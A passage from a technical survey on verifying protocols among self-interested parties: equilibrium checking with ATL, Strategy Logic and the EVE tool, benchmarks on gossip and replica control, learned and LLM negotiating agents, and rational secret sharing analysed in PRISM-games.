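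All these algorithms assume perfect information, although protocols exist largely to handle what participants cannot see. Brice and colleagues argue that the assumption is harmless. The most important secrets are cryptographic keys, and the graph already accounts for them by allowing only the messages that a participant can build. A protocol that relies on attackers' ignorance makes an attack unlikely but not impossible, since they might guess correctly, so an analyst should treat them as if they knew everything.

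The argument works for a fixed protocol because the honest participants follow given instructions, so extra information changes nothing for them and only adds options for attackers. The check can therefore err only by being too strict. It rejects a protocol that attackers could break only with an improbable guess, even if guessing incorrectly would leave the attackers themselves wronged. Randomized contract signing would fail the check for this reason, since it relies on such guesses being unlikely to succeed.

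A Mealy machine reads the whole state of the game, including messages that its player never saw, so the modeller has to make sure that its instructions depend only on what the player observes. The rule for the three-way trade meets this condition. Bob sends nothing while an item due to him is missing, and he can do this without knowing whether Alice or Charlie withheld it.

The search for a new protocol has no such safeguard, because Prover chooses the honest participants' moves with full knowledge of the state. If Alice gets her receipt only by matching a bit that Bob has hidden, Prover can see the bit and have her match it. The algorithm would then report that a safe protocol exists, even though Alice could not carry it out. Brice and colleagues concede that the search may therefore need to model imperfect information. They leave this to future work and expect the complexity to be much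 higher.

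## Gossip and replica-control protocols checked at equilibrium

The algorithm of Brice and colleagues decides whether a coalition can harm an outsider without harming any of its own members. Rational verification addresses other questions about rational participants, such as whether every user of a shared file eventually gets to write to it. It checks a temporal property chosen by the analyst on the runs that rational players could produce, usually the runs of Nash equilibria. It is close to correctness under a solution concept, but uses temporal formulas in place of payoff tables.

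### Why ATL cannot hold a strategy fixed

In naive contract signing, suppose Alice plans to send her signature and Bob plans to reply. If Bob would rather cheat by keeping her signature and sending nothing back, he gains by stopping instead of replying. The closest ATL formula, ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F *cheated*, is false at the start because Alice might not send. The formula is true only if Bob can cheat whatever Alice does, but whether he gains by stopping depends only on the strategy she has chosen.

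"No player gains by deviating" requires Alice's strategy to stay fixed while Bob changes his. Nesting one operator inside another does not achieve this, because the inner ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩ gives Bob a new strategy but also drops Alice's. Deleting moves from the model, as in the earlier test of (Sign, Sign), fixes her strategy for one profile only.

Logicians first tried to add the missing information from outside. *Preferences in Game Logics* (van Otterloo, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2004) added statements of the form "if these players want φ and act on it, ψ will result", and applied them to voting and fair division. *Reasoning about Temporal Properties of Rational Play* (Bulling, Jamroga and Dix, 2008) extended ATL with a set of plausible strategy profiles. While that set is in force, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ ranges only over plausible strategies, for the members of C and for everyone else. If the plausible profiles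 are the Nash equilibria, the formulas describe rational play. But somebody first has to define that set, which again requires a way to fix strategies.

ATL with strategy contexts, which Da Costa, Laroussinie and Markey studied in 2010, changes the operator so that a player's strategy stays in force until a later operator gives that player a new one.

### Nash equilibrium as a formula

Strategy Logic solves the problem by naming strategies. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it in 2007 for two players who take turns, and Mogavero, Murano and Vardi later extended it to any number of players who move simultaneously. The logic has variables for strategies, the quantifiers ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"), and a way to assign a variable to a player.

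Suppose each player has one goal, written in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL has the same temporal operators as ATL but no coalition operators, so an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. Let γ_A be Alice's goal and γ_B Bob's, and let (*x*, *y*)γ mean that γ is true of the run in which Alice follows *x* and Bob follows *y*. A Nash equilibrium exists if

∃*x* ∃*y* [ ∀*x*′ ((*x*′, *y*)γ_A → (*x*, *y*)γ_A) ∧ ∀*y*′ ((*x*, *y*′)γ_B → (*x*, *y*)γ_B) ]

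- ∃*x* ∃*y* picks a strategy for Alice and one for Bob. These are the candidates for an equilibrium.
- ∀*x*′ runs through everything Alice could do instead, while Bob keeps *y*.
- (*x*′, *y*)γ_A → (*x*, *y*)γ_A means that if some alternative reaches Alice's goal, her original strategy reaches it too. She therefore has nothing to gain.
- The last part is the same condition for Bob, with Alice keeping *x*.

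Take naive contract signing again. Alice's goal is F *a*, to hold Bob's signature, and Bob's is F *b*, to hold hers.

| Alice | Bob | Goals reached | Who gains by changing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| sends | replies | both | nobody |
| sends | stops | Bob's | nobody |
| stops | would reply | neither | Alice, by sending |
| stops | would stop | neither | nobody |

The third pair fails the formula because sending makes (*x*′, *y*)F *a* true while (*x*, *y*)F *a* is false. The other three pairs are equilibria.

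In the second one, Bob cheats Alice. With the payoffs used earlier for contract signing, this pair of strategies was not an equilibrium, because Alice preferred no exchange to being cheated. A single yes-or-no goal cannot express that preference, since F *a* is false in both outcomes. Giving her the goal G ¬*cheated* would remove the bad equilibrium, but then she would no longer care whether she gets a contract.

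### Three questions about equilibria

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) presents a method and a tool for answering three questions about a game with LTL goals.

- Non-Emptiness: is there a Nash equilibrium?
- E-Nash: is there a Nash equilibrium whose run satisfies the formula φ?
- A-Nash: does the run of every Nash equilibrium satisfy φ?

If φ is the completed exchange, F(*a* ∧ *b*), the answers for the table above are yes, yes and no.

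An algorithm for E-Nash also answers A-Nash, because all equilibria satisfy φ exactly when none satisfies ¬φ. An algorithm for Non-Emptiness answers E-Nash if one adds two players to the game, one setting a bit *p* and the other a bit *q*. The first has the goal φ ∨ (*p* ↔ *q*) and the second φ ∨ ¬(*p* ↔ *q*). If the run satisfies φ, both achieve their goals. If it doesn't, only one does, and the other can achieve theirs by flipping their bit. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies φ.

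### Winners, losers and punishment

Strategies can have memory, so there are infinitely many of them and checking every strategy profile is impossible. Gutierrez and colleagues search for a run instead. A player who reaches their goal has no reason to deviate, so only the players who miss theirs need to be checked. For each possible set of winners, the algorithm does the following.

1. For each loser *j*, it computes the punishment region, which contains the states from which all the other players together can keep *j* from reaching the goal, whatever *j* does.
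2. It deletes every state outside the losers' punishment regions. It also deletes every combination of moves that a loser could change alone so as to land outside their own region.
3. In what remains of the graph, it searches for a run that satisfies the goals of all the winners.

If such a run exists, the players have an equilibrium in which everybody follows it and, if a loser *j* leaves it, the others switch to punishing *j*. Conversely, every equilibrium run remains after the deletions. If a loser could move to a state outside their punishment region, no strategy of the others could then prevent them from winning, so they would gain by deviating.

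In the signing example with Bob as the only winner, Bob can always refuse to reply, so Alice's punishment region contains every state except the one where both hold a signature. If Alice sends her signature and Bob then stops, the run stays inside this region and satisfies F *b*, so the algorithm finds the equilibrium in which Bob cheats Alice.

The first step is a worst-case question that ATL* was designed to express, because *j*'s punishment region is the set of states where ⟨⟨everyone except *j*⟩⟩¬γⱼ is true. In a turn-based game, ATL* can also express the rest of the test, provided the graph records progress towards each goal. An equilibrium in which at least the players in *W* win exists if all the players together can produce a run that satisfies the goals in *W* and never leaves the punishment region of any player outside *W*. This condition is not sufficient when players move simultaneously,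 because being in *j*'s region only means that some joint move of the others punishes *j*, and the run may use a different one.

A Nash equilibrium can rely on punishments that the punishers would not want to carry out. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the goal F(*a* ∧ *b*). She never sends, and he plans to stop if she sends. Neither can complete the exchange by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, although Bob would defeat his own goal by carrying out his plan. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history. Brice proves that deciding whether a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is NP-complete for parity goals.

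### Solving the parity games

To compute the punishment regions, the algorithm first turns each LTL goal into a parity condition, which assigns a number to each state and requires the smallest number that recurs infinitely often to be even. It does this by combining an automaton for the goal with the game graph, as in model checking for ATL*. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes this product as the standard way to turn temporal goals into parity games. For the goal GF *p* ("*p* is true infinitely often"), two numbers are enough, with 0 on states where *p* is true and 1 on all others.

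Finding where the others can punish *j* then means solving a parity game between them and *j*. At each step the others commit to a joint move before *j* replies, because a punishment has to work against every reply. *Lasso Games* (2026) notes that the winner of a parity game always has a memoryless winning strategy. Whichever side wins, this strategy is a short proof of the answer, so the problem is in both NP and coNP.

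In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues published the first algorithm that solves parity games in quasipolynomial time. Its running time is at most the number of states raised to a power that grows logarithmically, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) also gives a quasipolynomial bound, using a more general method that covers games with random moves as well.

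Faster solvers speed up only the second step, solving the parity game. The automata may already have made that game enormous, and Gutierrez and colleagues found that building it took most of the time in their experiments. Overall, their method takes time polynomial in the number of states of the original game, exponential in the number of players and doubly exponential in the length of the goals.

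### Gossip between replica managers

Gutierrez and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment) and tried it on two distributed computing protocols. They chose the protocols to measure the tool's speed, not to resolve any doubts about the protocols themselves.

In a gossip protocol, computers keep their copies of data current by periodically exchanging updates. The model has several replica managers, each either serving clients or gossiping. A serving manager can continue to serve or switch to gossiping. A gossiping manager waits until at least one other manager is gossiping, then returns to serving at the next step. Each manager *i* has the goal GF ¬*serving*ᵢ, which means to gossip infinitely often.

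*n* managers give 2ⁿ states. A serving manager has two moves and a gossiping manager has one, so there are 3ⁿ transitions in total. Eight managers give 256 states and 6,561 transitions.

EVE verified that no equilibrium has all the managers gossiping forever, and that in every equilibrium at least one manager serves clients infinitely often. Under the rules just given, both properties hold on every run, whether or not the managers play rationally, because whenever all of them gossip at once, they all return to serving at the next step.

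The goals do matter for another property that Gutierrez and colleagues mention, which is that the managers keep exchanging news. Without goals, all the managers could serve clients forever and let their copies diverge. But each manager can guarantee its own goal by switching to gossiping and, if necessary, waiting there. A player that can guarantee its goal achieves it in every Nash equilibrium, so in equilibrium every manager gossips infinitely often. No manager can then wait alone forever, because another eventually joins it. For this protocol, checking the ATL* formula ⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩GF ¬*serving*ᵢ for each manager would have been enough.

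### Voting on access to shared data

The second model is a modified version of Gifford's replica-control protocol, which uses votes to keep two processes from changing the same data at once. Players 1 to *n* stand in a queue. In state *q*ᵢ, player *i* requests access and the others vote. If a majority of all players vote yes, the game moves to *q*₀ and player *i* gets access. Otherwise it is the next player's turn. The last state of the queue, *q*ₙ, leads only to *q*₀, and from *q*₀ the queue starts again. Each player's goal is to get access infinitely often.

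Gutierrez and colleagues report that, in every equilibrium, the data never goes without updates and each player gets access infinitely often. The first result again holds in every run, because *q*ₙ always leads to *q*₀.

The second result does not follow from the rules as described. Suppose everybody always votes no. One yes vote is not a majority, so nobody can change any decision alone, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. Yet only player *n* ever gets access, because *q*ₙ leads to *q*₀ whatever the vote. Either the model in the experiment contained something the description omits, or the reported answer is wrong. In both the all-no equilibrium and the one in which two signers who both want a contract never start, a better outcome requires several players to change together.

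### Running times

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two other tools. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria for simpler goals than LTL, and MCMAS checks Strategy Logic but considers only memoryless strategies. Each cell below gives the seconds needed for Non-Emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash, in that order. A dash means the tool did not finish within two hours.

| Protocol | Players | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
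|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 3 | 0.09 / 0.43 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 26.7 / 27.9 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Gossip | 4 | 0.42 / 3.5 / 1.4 | 0.76 / 548 / 549 | 761 / 3,258 / 3,273 |
| Gossip | 6 | 16.6 / 634 / 336 | 255 / – / – | – / – / – |
| Gossip | 8 | 4,697 / – / – | – / – / – | – / – / – |
| Replica control | 5 | 1.4 / 2.7 / 2.9 | 6.9 / 1,547 / 1,555 | 1,729 / 6,591 / – |
| Replica control | 8 | 167 / 486 / 747 | – / – / – | – / – / – |

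MCMAS was the fastest tool for two or three players but slowed abruptly with more. The E-Nash and A-Nash figures exaggerate EVE's lead. PRALINE and MCMAS cannot answer these questions directly, so Gutierrez and colleagues had to add the two bit-setting players to the models, which made the games larger. Non-Emptiness is a fairer comparison. PRALINE was close to EVE on it with four gossiping managers, but with seven, EVE took 203 seconds and PRALINE took 5,156.

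Even in EVE's best case, these systems are small. The largest gossip model has 256 states, far fewer than Brice and colleagues' three-signer contract-signing model allows.

The tools also use different definitions of equilibrium. In one three-player game, EVE found an equilibrium where PRALINE and MCMAS found none. Strategies in EVE can depend on every move the players have made, while those in the other two depend only on the states of the game. If two deviations lead to the same state, players who know only the state cannot tell whom to punish.

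Gutierrez and colleagues count this as an advantage of EVE, because it gives the same answer for any two bisimilar models, which behave the same step by step. The other tools can find an equilibrium in one and none in the other. For protocols, however, the choice is also an assumption about what the players know. In the three-way trade without a trusted third party, Bob doesn't know whether Alice or Charlie withheld his item, so an equilibrium that depends on punishing the right one is no use to him. Modelling what each player observes would avoid this assumption, but with imperfect information and more than two players, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an equilibrium exists.

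### The price of richer goals

For LTL goals, all three questions are 2EXPTIME-complete, so EVE's method is about as good as any can be in the worst case. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, examined how much one saves by restricting the goals. One restriction is GR(1), which allows only formulas of the form

(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF φ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF φₙ)

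where each ψ and φ describes a single state. A typical example is "if requests keep coming, grants keep coming". The other restriction replaces temporal goals with mean payoffs. Each state is worth some number to each player, and players care about their long-run average.

| Players' goals | Property to check | Complexity of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
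| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The gossip managers' goals are already in GR(1), and so are the basic requirements of fair exchange. A party that obtains evidence keeps it, so "Bob eventually has NRO" means the same as "Bob has NRO infinitely often". Alice is protected in a given run if she gets her receipt whenever Bob gets his evidence, which can therefore be written as GF NRO → GF NRR. A non-repudiation protocol with three or four participants belongs in the lowest-complexity row of the table, although the size of its game graph remains a problem.

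Strategy Logic is far harder to check. Mogavero, Murano, Perelli and Vardi (2014) proved in *Reasoning About Strategies* that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to check its formulas. Each switch between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" can add another exponential. The Nash formula has only one such switch, so checking it stays within 2EXPTIME. Restricting players to memoryless strategies, as MCMAS does, also makes checking easier, because a program can go through them one at a time without using much memory.

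A different notion of rationality can take less computation to check than Nash equilibrium. In *Pareto-Rational Verification*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022) assume that the system under test follows a fixed program and treat everything around it as one agent with several goals. This agent produces only Pareto-optimal runs, meaning that no other run compatible with the program achieves all the same goals and at least one more. In one of their examples, the system is a self-driving car at a crossroads and its surroundings are two other cars and the traffic lights, with goals such as eventually turning each light green.

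Checking that the system meets its objective in all these runs is PSPACE-complete for LTL. The problem is easier because a single agent has nobody to punish, so the algorithm only compares runs. The assumption suits attackers who work together, but it is doubtful for people who only share a network, since they have no common reason to settle on a Pareto-optimal result.

### When there is no equilibrium

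"All equilibria satisfy φ" is true when there are no equilibria. EVE answers A-Nash by searching for an equilibrium that violates φ, and it finds none both when every equilibrium satisfies φ and when no equilibrium exists. The analyst must therefore also check Non-Emptiness.

In a variant of the exchange, Alice gets her receipt only if she and Bob pick the same bit. They pick at the same time, and she wants the receipt while he wants her not to have it. Whatever the two bits are, one player would have done better by picking the other bit, so the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. A-Nash is therefore true for both "Alice gets her receipt" and "Alice never gets her receipt".

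This cannot happen in a turn-based game with yes-or-no temporal goals and perfect information. Once the automata for the goals are part of the graph, every state either gives player *j* a strategy that guarantees their goal or lies in *j*'s punishment region. If all players follow such a strategy wherever they have one, a player who still misses their goal was never in a state that gave them one. The run therefore stayed inside that player's punishment region, so it belongs to an equilibrium. Since many protocol models are turn-based, the problem mostly concerns models with simultaneous or hidden moves, and players with finer preferences than a yes-or-no goal.

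Jamroga and colleagues avoid such false reassurance with the opposite convention, which requires every profile to meet the objective if no equilibrium exists.

Brice studies a related problem, in which a system follows a fixed strategy and must meet its specification against all rational responses of the other players. The system could do this trivially by leaving the other players with no rational response, which Brice calls the temptation of chaos. For example, some mean-payoff games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

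Brice fixes this by testing the system against every response that is as rational as possible. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever has happened so far. The new test agrees with the old one when exact equilibria exist, and otherwise uses the responses that come as close as possible to equilibrium. For mean-payoff games, this test is P^NP-complete (P^NP is also called Δ₂ᵖ).

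The repair works only if payoffs can differ by small amounts. With yes-or-no goals, a player who deviates gains either nothing or the whole payoff. So if no exact equilibrium exists, the smallest workable ε is 1, which makes every response count as rational. The test then becomes the convention of Jamroga and colleagues, applied to responses. Alternatively, players can choose at random, which gives the game with the two bits an equilibrium.

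### Agents whose programs are learned

All these methods search a model of the game. No such model is available when the participants are programs that learned their behaviour by trial and error in an environment whose probabilities are unknown. For this case, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, train agents to find an equilibrium and then test the result by sampling.

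Each agent has a temporal goal, defined over runs of limited length, and a threshold for the probability of reaching it. An example is "collect one of your own coins before any of the other player's, with probability at least 0.4". An automaton tracks the goal, as in EVE. At the end of a run, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal. The agents learn strategies from these rewards.

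Adalat and colleagues then run the finished strategies 1,000 times and count successes. By a standard inequality, the observed frequency is within 0.043 of the true probability of success with 95% confidence. This part of the test therefore gives a guarantee for these particular strategies.

The test for equilibrium is weaker. Each agent in turn is trained further for a fixed time while the others are frozen, and the stability score is the sum of the agents' gains. A low score means only that the agents gained little from the extra training, and a better deviation may still exist. Adalat and colleagues state that the score cannot certify an equilibrium.

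The researchers tried several learning methods on eight games, including pursuit on a grid, a repeated stag hunt and a shared orchard. In six of them, the most successful agent reached its goal in more than 90% of runs. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because they cover only the best combination of method and agent for each game. In the orchard game, the best agent succeeded in 82% of runs, but the stability score was 0.206, about four times the level at which the researchers call for more training. They prove convergence to equilibrium for only one method, under certain conditions, and that method finished only the stag hunt. In the other games, it was still running after 96 hours.

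Training can also fail because the requirement is impossible to meet. In one pursuit game, a guard was supposed to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, but an intruder who plays well can hold that probability to about 0.13. Adalat and colleagues accept an equilibrium only if no player can gain more than 0.05 by switching strategies, so the guard's probability cannot exceed about 0.18 in any equilibrium they accept, however long the agents train. They could show this only because the game was small enough for them to calculate the value 0.13. Sampling alone would not have shown whether the threshold was impossible or the training too short.

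Agents built on language models raise the same difficulty, since nobody can write down their strategies. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) place a checker between two negotiating agents instead of trying to verify them in advance. The checker compares each message with the negotiation's rules before delivering it. For example, it sends back an offer with the wrong turn number and keeps a sealed bid from reaching other bidders. Albayaydh and Zhao describe this as deliberately much lighter than model checking, because it covers only the messages the agents actually send.

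In the first experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the reverse values. The total value is highest, at 400, when each agent gets all of the good it prefers, while an even split of both goods yields 300. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two small Llama models.

| Condition | Smaller model: agreements, efficiency | Larger model: agreements, efficiency |
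|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90%, 0.75 | 93%, 0.76 |
| Fixed message format | 100%, 0.76 | 100%, 0.84 |
| Fixed format and checker | 100%, 0.78 | 100%, 0.83 |

Efficiency is the total value of an agreement divided by 400. In free conversation, the agents did about as well as an even split. The fixed format affected the larger model's results more clearly than the checker did. The checker mainly made the smaller model more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of its efficiency from 0.152 to 0.083. Even the difference in agreements is doubtful for the smaller model, because the scoring program had missed agreements in two of its three apparent failures in free conversation.

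In another experiment, three agents had to divide five tasks and reached agreement once in 24 attempts. Because of a set-up error, the agents received the same instructions in every condition, so the result cannot show whether the format or the checker would have helped.

The remaining experiment was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a best strategy whatever the others do, because a bid affects whether one wins but not the price one pays. The bidder with the highest value, 90, won every auction with both models. The larger model bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while the smaller model did so once and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

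Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee of truthful bidding held for one model and failed for the other. But if the other bidders bid their values of 40 and 65, the smaller model's untruthful bids would win at a price of 65, just as a truthful bid would. The model could not have gained by bidding differently, so its bids are compatible with a Nash equilibrium. The checker could not have settled this, because an untruthful bid is a valid message, and whether a bidder could have gained by bidding differently depends on its private value and on runs that never took place.

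## Secret sharing among self-interested parties

A yes-or-no goal cannot represent how a party weighs a small chance of a large gain against a safe but smaller one, a choice that is central to secret sharing. A dealer splits a secret among *n* parties so that any *m* can reconstruct it, while fewer than *m* learn nothing about it. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer picks a random polynomial *f* of degree *m* − 1 whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives party *i* the value *f*(*i*). Any *m* of these values determine the polynomial, while fewer leave every value of *f*(0) possible.

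*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of heirs whose benefactor has hidden a pot of gold and divided its location among them in this way.

Cryptographers traditionally assume that some parties are honest and the rest may do anything. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked what happens if all of them are self-interested. They assume that a party's payoff depends only on who learns the secret. Each party wants first to learn it, and second for as few others as possible to learn it. The heirs fit this description because each gets more gold if fewer people find it.

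### Why nobody sends a share

If the parties broadcast their shares simultaneously, Alice's choice to send or withhold hers does not affect what she receives. If exactly *m* − 1 others send their shares, she can reconstruct the secret either way, but those others need her share to do so. She never gains by sending it. Withholding therefore weakly dominates sending, just as stopping dominates signing for Bob in naive contract signing.

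If *m* is smaller than *n*, everybody sending their share is still a Nash equilibrium, because one missing share makes no difference. Halpern and Teague consider this equilibrium unreasonable because it relies on weakly dominated strategies. They require an equilibrium that survives iterated deletion, which removes all weakly dominated strategies, then those that become dominated among the rest, and so on.

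Adding rounds does not help if everybody knows when the protocol must end. Nobody has a reason to reveal anything in the last round, so the procedure deletes strategies that reveal something then. The previous round then becomes the last one that matters, and the argument repeats until nobody sends anything. The full proof is harder because whether a strategy is dominated depends on which other strategies remain.

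*Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can be a Nash equilibrium. This is too strong when *m* is smaller than *n*, because there is then an equilibrium in which everybody sends. The result also depends on iterated deletion, and Halpern and Teague note that it does not hold for subgame-perfect equilibrium.

They extend the argument to the fair exchange of secrets. All the protocols they could find for this task had a known limit on their running time, which makes them unsuitable for selfish parties by this standard.

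### Coins that hide the last round

The solution is to keep the parties from knowing which round will reveal the secret. In Halpern and Teague's first version, three parties need all three shares to recover the secret. Each tosses a coin and must send its share if the coin lands heads, and afterwards they all reveal their coins. If somebody has cheated or everyone has the secret, the protocol stops. Otherwise, the dealer issues new shares and they try again.

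A party that tosses heads and withholds its share learns the secret alone if both others also toss heads, which has probability 1/4. With probability 3/4, the others catch the cheat and nobody ever learns the secret. But this version is flawed because, if exactly two coins land heads, the party with tails receives two shares and learns the secret alone without cheating.

The final version removes this case. Each party secretly picks a bit, which is 1 with probability α. The parties then exchange masked versions of their bits. From these, each party can work out whether the number of 1s is odd, but not what the other two bits are. A party sends its share only if its own bit is 1 and the number of 1s is odd.

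| Number of 1s | Who sends a share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | nobody | new attempt |
| 1 | the party with the 1 | new attempt |
| 3 | everybody | everybody learns the secret |

A party that is supposed to send knows that the other two bits are equal. The probability that both are 1 is

α² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

Suppose a party gets 2 for learning the secret alone, 1 if everybody learns it and 0 if nobody does. With α = 0.3, a party that withholds its share learns the secret alone with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 0.16, so withholding is worth about 0.31. Sending is worth 1, because the honest protocol continues until everybody has the secret. With α = 0.6, the probability is about 0.69 and withholding is worth about 1.38, so withholding is better. The two options are equally good at α = 0.5.

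A larger payoff for learning the secret alone requires a smaller α, which slows the protocol. Halpern and Teague give its expected running time as 5/α³ rounds. If the other two payoffs stay at 1 and 0, the limits are as follows.

| Payoff for learning alone | α must be below | Expected rounds at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 40 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 135 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 320 |
| 101 | 1/11 | 6,655 |

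Halpern and Teague divide larger numbers of parties into three groups, whose leaders run the same protocol. The protocol requires simultaneous broadcasts, messages that always arrive after exactly one round, and a dealer who remains available. Halpern and Teague conjecture that no such mechanism exists for networks without a limit on message delays.

### Protocols that depend on the payoffs

To choose α, the designer must know roughly how much each party would gain by learning the secret alone. Halpern and Teague left open whether one mechanism could work for all payoffs that fit their assumptions. Jamroga and colleagues' theorem on validity does not settle this question, because it also covers payoffs that do not fit those assumptions.

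Halpern and Teague ruled out two-party mechanisms altogether, but in their model the dealer can hand out only genuine shares. A later mechanism by Kol and Naor gives the two parties lists of possible secrets, most of them fake, so neither knows in which round the real one will appear. In *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, Asharov and Lindell prove that no single two-party mechanism works regardless of the parties' utilities.

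Asharov and Lindell's proof uses three payoffs: U if both parties learn the secret, U⁺ for learning it alone, and U⁻⁻ if only the other party learns it. From these they define

β = (U − U⁻⁻) / (U⁺ − U⁻⁻)

and use the smaller of the two parties' values. The secret is a long random string that nobody can guess at the start. In outline, the proof runs as follows.

1. A party that quits just before sending its message in some round still receives the other's message for that round. In an equilibrium this must not pay, so the party's chance of knowing the secret can exceed the other's by at most 2β.
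2. Each party's chance of knowing the secret therefore rises by at most about 2β per round, reaching at most 2*i*β after *i* rounds.
3. If the expected number of rounds is *r*, the protocol finishes within 2*r* rounds at least half the time. The chances for these rounds must therefore add up to at least 1/2.
4. Their sum is at most about 4β*r*², so *r* must be at least 1/√(8β).

The full proof gives the slightly weaker bound 1/(8√β). If U is 1, U⁻⁻ is 0 and U⁺ is 10,000, the bound is only 12.5 rounds. But it grows without limit as U⁺ increases, so no single protocol with a fixed expected length can work for all payoffs. The bound holds even if the parties can send messages simultaneously.

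Asharov and Lindell also show that a two-party mechanism that worked for every U⁺ would be fair even against a party whose only aim is to break it. If an attack succeeded even once in a thousand attempts, a large enough U⁺ would make it profitable, so the mechanism would no longer be an equilibrium. A mechanism that must work for every U⁺ therefore has to meet the worst-case standard of ATL.

With three or more parties, they avoid the dependence by assuming that once one other party knows the secret, a party no longer cares how many more learn it. Their mechanism lets at least one party learn the secret early. None of the remaining parties can then be the only one to know it, so the remaining parties can finish with a randomized protocol whose parameter is the same for all payoffs.

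Another option is to rely on a few honest parties. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) gives a two-round protocol in which everybody learns the secret with high probability if a small honest minority takes part alongside many rational parties.

### Probabilities, rewards and equilibria

ATL cannot express why Halpern and Teague's protocol works. The formula ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F *secret* is false, since the others can stay silent. A suitable logic needs probabilities for the random bits and rewards for the payoffs. It also needs an operator for equilibria, because the other parties pursue their own interests rather than helping or opposing Alice.

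Probabilistic ATL with rewards (rPATL) provides the first two. Its models are concurrent stochastic games, in which the players' moves determine the probability of each possible next state.

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥0.9[F φ] means that C has a strategy under which φ eventually holds with probability at least 0.9, whatever the others do.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩R≥5[F φ] means that C has a strategy under which the expected reward collected before φ holds is at least 5, whatever the others do.

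Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, add an equilibrium operator for any number of coalitions and implement it in the model checker PRISM-games. An earlier version allowed only two coalitions, which is too few for three parties who act independently. For Alice, Bob and Charlie, one can write

⟨⟨Alice : Bob : Charlie⟩⟩max≥3 (R_A[F *end*] + R_B[F *end*] + R_C[F *end*])

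where R_A is Alice's expected payoff, and R_B and R_C are those of the other two. The formula is true if some subgame-perfect equilibrium with the largest total payoff has a total of at least 3. With the payoffs 2, 1 and 0, everybody learning the secret gives exactly this total. For goals without a time limit, nobody knows whether exact equilibria of this kind always exist, so the tool accepts profiles in which no player can gain more than a small ε.

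The algorithm evaluates the operator by backward induction. At each state, it solves a one-step game whose payoffs are the values already computed for the next states. If the game has no last step, the algorithm repeats this calculation until the values converge, which requires that play eventually reach a point where no player's result can change.

Solving the one-step games is the bottleneck. Players may randomize, so for each player the algorithm tries every set of actions that might have positive probability. Three players with two actions each give 27 combinations of such sets, while three players with five actions each give 29,791. The numerical solver took 5,801 seconds on one game with three players and five actions each.

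### The protocol in PRISM-games

Kwiatkowska and colleagues used the tool to check Halpern and Teague's protocol with three types of agent. An altruistic agent always follows the rules, a rational agent may withhold its share to increase its payoff, and a byzantine agent sometimes fails and sends or computes wrong values. The rules they describe resemble those of the first coin version, but their results confirm the cheating condition of the final version.

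With one rational and two altruistic agents, everybody learns the secret if α is below 0.5. From 0.5 upwards, the rational agent cheats, and its expected payoff rises as α approaches 1. Replacing one or both altruistic agents with rational ones gives the same results, and the added rational agents get the same payoff as the altruistic ones they replace. If one of the two altruistic agents is byzantine instead, cheating becomes worthwhile at α = 0.4, because honest play is less valuable when a partner may fail.

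The following models have α = 0.3 and a limit of ten rounds. The byzantine agent fails with probability 0.2.

| Agents | States | Transitions | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rational, 2 altruistic | 4,279 | 5,676 | 0.6 s |
| 1 rational, 1 byzantine, 1 altruistic | 7,095 | 9,900 | 0.9 s |
| 2 rational, 1 altruistic | 8,525 | 11,330 | 25.8 s |
| 3 rational | 17,017 | 22,638 | 96.1 s |

The tool also shows that, with α = 0.3 and altruistic partners, the incentive to cheat shrinks as the limit on the number of rounds rises, and eventually disappears. The payoffs 2, 1 and 0 illustrate why. In the last round, a rational agent loses nothing by withholding its share. In earlier rounds, it risks losing the value of the remaining rounds, and at α = 0.3 withholding stops being worthwhile once that value exceeds 0.09/0.49, or about 0.18. If the agent's only choice is whether to send, the value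 exceeds this threshold when at least five further rounds remain, so the agent cheats only in the last five. This does not contradict the result about protocols of fixed length, because altruistic partners send their shares even when they have no incentive to.

### Equilibria with the best total

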